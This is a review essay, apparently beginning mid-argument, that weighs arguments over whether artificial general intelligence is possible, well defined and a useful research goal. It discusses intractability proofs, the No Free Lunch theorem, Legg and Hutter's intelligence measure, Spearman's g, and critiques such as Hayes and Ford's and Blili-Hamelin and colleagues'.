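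This answer weakens the evidence for AGI without supporting impossibility, as Landgrebe and Smith themselves say. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it look worse. The 23% figure is also a year old. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail on constantly renewed tests whose content is absent from their training data. The proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes problem counts against this prediction if the company's report is accurate, since a model could not have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

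An older version of the argument has also fared poorly. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI requires a program that can emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do so because dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. People have since taken GPT-4.5 for the human in most five-minute conversations. Five minutes of chat is a small part of human dialogue, but a partial model has gone further than one would expect from their argument.

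### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they grant that human cognition may be a form of computation. A program that behaves like a person would then exist in principle, but they argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time.

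They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something people do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and must find a program of limited size that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is suitable. The program has to do better than this by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin can be tiny and may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program can be just as small.

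The theorem is that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, a solver receives samples from a distribution and must say whether a small program predicts them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. Anyone with a fast method for Ingenia's task could solve this problem quickly by running the method on the samples several times, testing the best resulting program on fresh samples, and answering "perfect" if it beat chance. So there can be no fast method for Ingenia's task either. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on widely believed but unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even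 though their solutions are easy to check.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in lenient tests and fails in rigorous ones.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply later published in the same journal, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the flaw to the proof's assumption about the distribution. The proof requires a learning method to work for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but human behaviour is one particular distribution and is highly structured. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether human behaviour is hard to learn.

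The same proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system better at some patterns than others. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning algorithm is best across all possible problems, but one may still suit this problem. A defender of the proof might say that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become easy if the training data include the written steps, and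 the task may become artificial if the data omit them.

A further problem is that Ingenia only has to beat chance. Random characters almost never form a sensible reply, so a chatbot that replied sensibly once in a thousand times would easily beat chance. Existing chatbots do far better than that. Their performance makes it hard to believe that ordinary human conversation is as unlearnable as the theorem's worst cases, although no finite set of tests can refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow without limit.

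Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from the existence of people, though he doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible. Earth is a physical system that produced beings with human language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument overlooks that a problem can be hard in general but easy in a particular case, a point he makes himself in his reply to the theorem. Still, anyone who says that no physical process can feasibly produce general intelligence has to explain how people came to exist.

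### Whether an unreachable goal can guide

Suppose that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. The comparison helps defenders of AGI. A perfect forecast is out of reach, and Landgrebe and Smith think it always will be. But with one day's warning of a storm, a coastal town can bring in its boats. With two days' warning it can also move patients out of the hospital, and with three it can evacuate everyone. Each improvement is worth having even if no other follows, and forecasters can use the perfect forecast as a standard for finding the errors that remain.

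Landgrebe and Smith also accept that partial success in AI can be valuable. In 2019 they looked for dialogue systems that would be useful but far short of AGI, and in 2026 they called language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

Their book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Suppose a town closes its power station because an inventor has promised a wheel that will turn forever and generate electricity. The first prototype spins for an hour, the next for a day and the third for a week. By the inventor's measure this is a 168-fold improvement, but none of the wheels produces more energy than it takes to start it, and the town has no electricity. Somebody might find a use for the wheel's bearings, but the town has still given up its power station for a machine that will never work.

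If AGI is impossible, some work towards it could still be useful, while some decisions that rely on it would do harm. A company that sells a useful coding assistant has made something of value even if AGI never comes. A government that stopped training doctors because it expected AGI to replace them soon could be left with too few doctors. That would be a bad decision even if AGI were possible, because there is a fair chance that it will come late. Impossibility is therefore a strong reason against commitments that are useful only if AGI arrives, and a much weaker one against using AGI as a direction for research.

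Partial success can also do harm. van Rooij and colleagues say that people should not try to engineer human-level cognition. This doesn't follow from infeasibility alone, but they also argue that decoys mislead cognitive scientists who treat them as models of the mind. Part of this argument doesn't depend on their theorem. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, and someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell which program produced it. For the same reason, a machine could reach AGI without teaching psychologists much.

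That would remain true even if somebody built AGI tomorrow, so it is an objection to one version of the goal, which is to build a mind in order to explain minds. It doesn't count against building AGI to cure diseases or write software. Even in psychology the objection is limited, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that simulations can show how a mind might work.

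## Whether general intelligence is a clear enough thing to aim at

A goal that nobody can reach may still guide people if they can tell when they are getting closer. Weather forecasters can, because they know a perfect forecast would match the weather. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AGI gives AI researchers no such standard. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, objected to the method in his argument about compounding errors, but here he objects to the goal. He and his co-authors doubt that "general intelligence" names anything definite for a method to achieve.

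### Whether people are general

People usually explain general intelligence by pointing to themselves. An educated adult can plan a journey, climb stairs and recognise a face, and with training can become a plumber, a doctor or a mathematician. Goldfeder and colleagues think this reasoning is circular, because it defines generality by what humans can do and then uses humans as the model of it. They think evolution made people specialists in whatever kept their ancestors alive, and they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier to program than walking. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him, so they conclude that he is only good at chess for a human. Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about machines, whose abilities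 may look uneven only because we have made ourselves the standard.

The chess example shows that people are not very good at one task, but generality is about how many tasks they can do or learn. Carlsen can also read a contract, comfort a friend and pick up a new game from its rules, and the program that beats him can do none of these. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A person can therefore be worse than a machine at chess but far more general. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human generality has limits, since no amount of practice would let anyone multiply two fifty-digit numbers in a second, but those limits make generality a matter of degree rather than an illusion.

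### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful definition of the goal must pass three tests. It must be feasible, because a theoretically impossible goal has doubtful value. It must be internally consistent, so that a definition that claims to be general really is general. And it must be assessable, meaning researchers can measure progress and derive smaller goals from it. They apply the tests to a list of definitions, including one from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and find that all of them fail.

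| Definition, and whom they credit | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general, and the aim is too narrow |
| Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (Morris and co-authors) | Not consistent | Work of economic worth is only a subset of tasks |
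| Pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do (Hassabis) | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| A wide range of tasks at or above human level (Morris and co-authors) | Not feasible | Finite resources do not allow it |
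| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | No finite agent can do well in every computable environment |
| Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition twice in their table. In one row they credit it to Morris and her co-authors and reject it as inconsistent, and in another they credit it to OpenAI and reject it as impossible to assess. The two verdicts are compatible, since they explain that some definitions fail in several ways and that they highlight one failure for each. But the table contains six definitions, not seven, and the repeated one shows how much a verdict depends on which feature the judge happens to look at.

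The four verdicts of inconsistency all depend on the word "general", which doesn't have to mean "covering everything". A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "the abilities of a well-educated adult", the supposed inconsistency would disappear and the target would stay the same. It would also do well on the other two tests, because well-educated adults show that a physical system can have this combination of abilities, and graders have already scored two models against it.

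Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling over a word. They reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its end goal, and that the belief in human generality has led people to define AGI as imitating humans, which is "far too limited a goal". Their worry about ambition is fair, but they could not call the target too narrow unless they understood fairly well what it was.

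The other verdicts are also open to dispute. People perform a wide range of tasks at human level with finite time and energy, so finite resources alone cannot rule out the definition by Morris and her co-authors. A growing list of tasks also need not prevent testing for AGI as OpenAI defines it. Statisticians measure inflation even as shops introduce new products, by choosing a basket of goods and updating it periodically. Evaluators could choose a sample of paid tasks in the same way, once they had settled what counts as "most".

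### Hassabis's reply, and the answer to it

LeCun said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that Meta avoided the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In December 2025 he went further on a podcast, saying there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

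In this dispute, universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about people. He grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but says that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares both the brain and the large models behind chatbots to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

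Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two kinds of intelligence, because they deny that people have either. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, they argue that people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

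Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An old laptop with unlimited time and memory would meet it, because it could run any program, including any learning program, but nobody would call the laptop generally intelligent. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that a universal machine usually runs far more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes acting well in the time available, the universal machine may also be much less intelligent.

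Goldfeder and colleagues apply a standard that is too hard. Suppose someone has to answer yes or no on the basis of ten yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for answering, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn one. No person or other physical system could master more than a tiny fraction of them, so everything fails the standard, and it can't be used to distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

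A more useful standard is how far someone can get beyond familiar problems with realistic time and memory. Hassabis comes close to this when he says it is remarkable that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the 747. LeCun sometimes uses a similar standard. The Decoder later reported him citing a remark attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. By this standard people are limited but quite general, and the two men disagree more about what "general" means than about what people can do.

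### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem to reject any goal that covers everything computable. According to the theorem, no search or learning algorithm beats any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Lattimore and Hutter note in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that people often cite the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm can exist.

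In a small example, three boxes, a, b and c, each hold a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens one box and wins if it holds a 1. Each box holds a 1 in four of the eight arrangements, so if all eight are equally likely, every box gives the same chance of winning. Seeing what one box holds doesn't help the player predict the others either. If the player opens a and finds a 1, four arrangements remain, and b holds a 1 in two of them.

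Now suppose the numbers never decrease from a to c. Only four arrangements are left: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Opening c wins in three of the four, and opening a wins in only one. A player who finds a 1 in a also knows that b and c each contain a 1. Strategies that were equally good before now differ greatly in how often they win, because the problems have a pattern.

Learning can help even if every arrangement remains possible. Suppose the two uniform arrangements, 000 and 111, have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. A player who finds a 1 in box a should now give a 2/3 probability to a 1 in box b, rather than 1/2 as before. Guessing that the next box will match the last one is now a good general strategy, although it sometimes fails.

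The theorem therefore has little bearing on real problems unless they are as patternless as the set of all possible problems, weighted equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) likewise argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur and how well they suit a learner's inductive biases. It adds that highly complex, patternless data are extremely uncommon in practice.

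In a second version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues say that if a learner spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This is true if the shares are equal and each task needs a separate share. But a learner could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on without running out. Tasks also overlap, so effort spent on one can help with others, as when a child learns to read and can then use that skill on many books.

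### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is the definition that the theorem seems most likely to threaten, because it covers every computable environment. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, and it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

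The measure weights environments unequally, so the No Free Lunch theorem does not refute it directly. Legg and Hutter could not have made the weights equal anyway, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity or to zero. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces those four numbers and then 58, but people answer 10 because the simpler rule seems much more likely. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this kind of preference some learning algorithms do better on average than others, although the algorithms they describe for learning every kind of structured problem would need unlimited computing time.

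It is also odd to call a measure "not feasible." Legg and Hutter do not require an agent to do well in every environment. Even a weak agent gets some score, and engineers can try to build one that scores higher.

Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on the language in which programs are written, because the language affects how long each program is. Their formula leaves this language, which they call the reference machine, open. Suppose a designer invents a language in which the single digit 0 means "play chess" and every other program begins with ten 1s. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, while everything else together has a weight of less than 1/1,000, so a chess program with no other abilities could get nearly the highest possible score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the general result that, for any single environment, some reference machine makes an agent's score depend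 almost entirely on its performance in that environment. One remedy is to choose the reference machine with the fewest internal states.

Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is restricted. It also proves a No Free Lunch result for a version built from finite machines, so the theorem can apply again if the details of the measure change. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure emphasizes simple environments. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet by its account the ones that take 100 or fewer almost completely determine the score.

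Nobody can calculate the scores either, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo used such a substitute in his C-Test, a set of letter sequences of known complexity, and people's results on it were intuitively reasonable. But the C-Test only measures how well people find patterns, and universal intelligence is also supposed to cover acting in the world. Legg and Hutter's definition does worst on the third of the three tests that Goldfeder and colleagues set.

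### Spearman's g

GPT-5's score of 57% is the sum of its scores on ten abilities. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such a total measures one thing or only averages several. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects as different as classics and music. He proposed that one general factor, which he called g, contributes to every mental task, alongside abilities specific to each task. Psychologists have since found the same pattern of positive correlations in many other sets of tests.

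Psychologists study general intelligence with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. It can show that one number summarises the scores well, but not what produces them. Suppose every pair of tests in a set has a correlation of 0.5. A single factor that has a correlation of about 0.71 with each test would explain this exactly, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. But the same correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind had a thousand small, independent abilities and each test drew on 500 of them at random, any two tests would share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their correlation would again be about 0.5. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument in 1916.

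Critics also accuse psychologists of circular reasoning. Test designers choose questions that seem to require intelligence, drop those that don't fit with the rest, then find a common factor in the answers and call it intelligence. On this view, the factor shows only that the designers chose questions consistently.

Psychometricians, the psychologists who design and study such tests, answer that the scores predict things outside the tests. Reviewing this research in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that a person's scores stay fairly stable over time and predict success in school and other mentally demanding pursuits. This is a good answer to the claim that g is merely a product of test design. It is still partly circular, because school exams resemble intelligence tests, and designers have valued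 intelligence tests for predicting school results since Alfred Binet's first one in 1905. The evidence also doesn't show whether g is a single ability or the combined effect of many.

The greater difficulty for AGI is that g describes differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlations and no g, even though people could do just as many things as they can now. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, makes the related point that g refers to a correlation among human abilities and doesn't show that humans are intelligent across all domains. So one can't refute LeCun by citing g or support him by doubting it.

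The correlations may not carry over to machines either. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, a combination that hardly occurs in people without amnesia. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using only a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions, while being nearly useless at anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies a similar assumption in talk of an "intelligence explosion", since intelligence can grow exponentially only if all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. If they can't, "human level" is a profile of abilities, and a machine can be above it in some abilities and below it in others. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to report the whole profile makes sense whatever the truth about g.

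### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has general intelligence. They admit that the concept is vague. According to Daily Nous, they say any exact threshold is arbitrary but people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, even though it is better than any human at arithmetic.

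They think we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they do and say, without requiring evidence of how they work inside. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence they propose. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans ever achieve it. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two levels.

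Chen and his co-authors also argue that some conditions for general intelligence are inessential. They say language models can qualify despite needing far more data than children, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took a year. They say the models don't need to set their own goals either, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. These replies suit a definition based on performance, but they would not satisfy Chollet, who defines intelligence by the speed of learning, or OpenAI, which requires a high degree of autonomy.

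Critics have objected both to the evidence and to the definition. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and his co-authors of changing what AGI has historically meant and of confusing success at individual tasks with intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds that they switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Daniel Story, in a comment on the Daily Nous post, notices a similar shift. Chen and his co-authors first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics point out that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, they call requiring such tasks an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition takes humans as its standard.

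Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an old difficulty for judging by behaviour alone, which is that good output doesn't prove intelligence. In principle, a table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would perform as well as a person, and nobody would call it intelligent, though it would be too big to fit in the universe. This difficulty matters much less to somebody who only wants AGI to do economically valuable work.

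Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already made this claim in October 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the best models of that year to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first true general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison suggests that work would continue after AI reached generality, since later computers have improved enormously on ENIAC.

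Weeks before the comment in *Nature*, Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). He and Chen's group were judging much the same systems but drew opposite conclusions. Researchers therefore can't judge from the term AGI alone how far they have to go, but they can with a definition that has a scoring scheme, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

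### Whether a vague goal can be a good one

Milton Mueller goes further than Chen's critics. In *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, December 2025), he calls the whole AGI construct incoherent. This is a stronger charge than vagueness, because nothing could be a round square, whereas "bald" clearly applies to some men even though others are hard to classify. The charge is plausible if AGI means a machine that does well at every computable task with finite resources. It's much less plausible if AGI means a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult, since such adults exist. The governance problem in Mueller's title doesn't depend on incoherence, because a coherent idea can also distract a government from more urgent work.

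Vagueness alone doesn't disqualify a goal. Health is vague too. Doctors can't say exactly how much a person's knee must hurt before that person stops being healthy, and the same physical condition can count as healthy at 80 and unwell at 20. Yet doctors have aimed at health for thousands of years with good results. A patient whose broken leg has healed is healthier than before, and doctors can lower a patient's blood pressure without first agreeing on a definition of health.

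The analogy with medicine only partly supports AGI as a goal, because most medical decisions depend on comparisons that nearly everybody accepts, whereas reasonable definitions of AGI can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system has expert skills in fifty fields but can't learn anything new, while another starts with few skills and learns a new one in an afternoon. OpenAI's definition favours the first and Chollet's favours the second. A laboratory has to choose between these definitions before "closer to AGI" can guide its work. One option is to favour adaptability, as Goldfeder and colleagues do.

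A choice of this kind is enough to set a direction for research, but promises and laws need something more exact. OpenAI, for example, has promised to step aside for a careful rival that is close to AGI. If Chen and his co-authors are right, the time for that decision has already passed, but if Hassabis was right in January 2026, it had not yet come. Drink-driving laws deal with the same difficulty by replacing the vague idea of being too drunk to drive with a limit for alcohol in the blood. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows before setting out what it is and how the police will measure it.

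## Whether AGI is a useful target for research

A laboratory could define AGI exactly, have good reason to think it possible, and still do worse research by aiming at it. In 1995, two years before Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI, Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* raised this kind of objection to Turing's imitation game, which some researchers still treated as the long-term goal of AI.

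### Birds, aeroplanes and the Turing Test

Hayes and Ford complain that the Turing Test can't measure partial progress. A player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose, so engineers could improve a program for years without changing the result. The test also rewards odd skills. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, sometimes deliberately mistyped a word, then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges in the same competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

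The goal also made successes look like failures. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in one field, sold well, but people called them "brittle" because they worked only in that field. People don't complain that a lawnmower only mows. Hayes and Ford would be happy with "useful idiot savants" that cut the grass or prepare a tax return.

They compare the Turing Test with early attempts at flight. For centuries inventors tried to build something like a bird. This made sense at first because nobody knew whether the feathers, the flapping or even the beak was essential. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers separated the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability and control, and solved them one at a time using box kites and launch catapults. People could recognise the aerofoil in a gull's wing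 only after engineers had discovered it through experiments with artificial flyers. A plane that flies at three times the speed of sound would still fail a Turing Test for flight, because it can't land on a branch as a bird can.

The analogy is a good argument against copying the only known example in every detail. It also applies, to some extent, to definitions of AGI modeled on a person. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, for instance, a system that far surpasses every mathematician gets the same ten points for math as one that equals a well-educated adult. A system that can't store new memories loses ten points whatever else it can do.

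But most definitions of AGI specify what a machine should be able to do and leave engineers free to achieve it by means not found in nature, as the Wright brothers did with flight. Flight was also a distant goal, and the Wrights kept that goal while dividing it into parts. They needed it to know which parts mattered, since a machine with excellent lift and no control would kill its pilot. The history of flight therefore supports having a distant goal with measurable parts. However, success would probably be harder to recognize for AGI than for flight, where anyone watching could see whether the machine had left the ground.

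Hayes and Ford also predicted that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless", but chatbots that many people mistake for humans have proved useful for writing, programming and much else. These chatbots are useful because they can handle ordinary language, not because they can deceive people, but the two abilities proved more closely related than Hayes and Ford expected.

### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) directs a similar criticism at AGI itself. It argues that a field will choose its goals badly if it treats AGI as its north star, the single distant aim that sets its direction. It doesn't argue that AGI is impossible or would be a disaster. The paper describes six traps that it says talk of AGI makes worse.

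An illusion of consensus arises when people share a word, assume that they share a goal, and so don't discuss what the goal should be. In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) asked Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, and two of her co-authors about Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, who had told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. Mitchell wondered what people thought Son was talking about. He could have meant a machine that does most paid work or one that passes a long list of psychological tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to such disagreement going unnoticed, not to disagreement itself. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but many of them know it and argue about it openly.

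A vague goal can also "supercharge" bad science. If researchers don't say in advance what would count as success, they can interpret almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a paper that found evidence of "imagination" in a model because it could link objects to their wider visual context. They object that people use such words without checking whether the model has anything like the human faculty. They also think researchers confuse exploring with testing. Suppose a laboratory gives twenty independent planning tests to a model that can't plan, and the model has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the laboratory had named a single test beforehand, the chance of a false pass would have been 5%, but the goal of "progress towards AGI" is too vague to determine which test to name.

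The trap of presuming value-neutrality is to treat a choice about values as a technical matter. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula for it counts any reward an agent gets from an environment, whether or not the agent did anything worthwhile to earn it. That is a choice about values, even though the formula seems to leave nothing to opinion.

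The choice of weights raises the same difficulty. GPT-5's 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale depends on weighting the ten domains equally. If long-term memory storage made up half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score about 32%. The two weightings reflect different views of how much it matters that a machine can keep learning, and neither is a mistake. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that research programmes and funders should explain why general intelligence is valuable.

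In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because luck or incentives favour it, even though its merits don't justify it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the decades in which most of the field neglected deep learning while industry "went all in" on expert systems. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware had become widely available. They see similar forces behind OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, and they suspect that researchers now chase scores even on Chollet's ARC. But expert systems were narrow, which Hayes and Ford praised, so luck or incentives can also favour a modest, specific goal.

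Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers leave for later by taking shortcuts. Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for, what it should learn from and how anyone will test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its ability to cope with data it hasn't seen. They cite an example from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, that engineers usually test a product under standard operating conditions, but nobody can say what those are for an algorithm that is supposed to work in any environment. Mitchell told Hendrix that developers also collect training data such as newspapers, cat pictures and fan fiction about the boy band NSYNC, and call it general without looking closely at what they have.

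The last trap, normalized exclusion, is to leave out people and disciplines whose knowledge would improve the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention image-recognition software used by Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted for more than eight years after it was first identified. They think AGI makes exclusion worse because a machine that is supposedly expert in everything seems to make human experts unnecessary. They also say that pursuing AGI now takes so much computing power that few researchers outside large companies can take part. This second complaint is about the method, since a method that needed less computing power would remove it.

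### Their remedies, and the case for a better definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and societal goals in highly specific terms. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. Finally, they want users, data annotators, experts from other fields and the people whom AI affects to help choose the goals.

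Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They say Morris and her co-authors already do some of this by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Morris's levels resemble the standard levels for self-driving cars, and such a standard could make its values explicit by specifying which risks each level is meant to address. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they "cannot rule out" efforts that avoid the traps and keep AGI as a goal. People will keep proposing new conceptions of AGI, and nobody can assess them all in advance.

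They still prefer to drop the goal, for three reasons. One is that people usually want AGI as a north star because they want a single, large vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is a fair objection to making AGI the aim of the whole field, but not to a few laboratories pursuing it. A field with many goals would have room for them, as it does for laboratories that work on translation or protein folding.

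They also think the term has acquired too much cultural significance for a definition to limit what people take it to mean. However carefully researchers define it, the words "intelligence" and "generality" can lead people to expect help with countless needs, and interested parties can use the resulting hopes and fears to ask for more power and money. A different name might solve this problem. Dario Amodei, for one, prefers the term "powerful AI".

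Their remaining reason is that grand unifying stories tend to blur the line between hype and reality. If the field must have one, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". By their own standard of specificity, this is a worse goal than AGI. They answer that researchers have well-established ways of testing whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. Those tests exist, but researchers can use them only after somebody has said which patients and which needs, and that more specific goal then guides the research.

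### Two aims for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with five years of funding has to choose between seeking "progress towards AGI" and trying to halve the share of cases of a certain cancer that doctors miss on scans, from 8% to 4%. These numbers are invented.

With the second aim, the laboratory knows what to measure. It could run a trial with two groups of about 550 patients who have the cancer, reading one group's scans in the usual way and the other's with the new system. If the system halved the rate of missed diagnoses from 8% to 4%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rate stayed at 8%, the laboratory would clearly have failed. With the first aim, the laboratory has to choose a definition before it can measure anything. Using Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, it might report that its model's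 score had risen from 57% to 62%, but a hospital couldn't tell from this whether the model would find more cancers.

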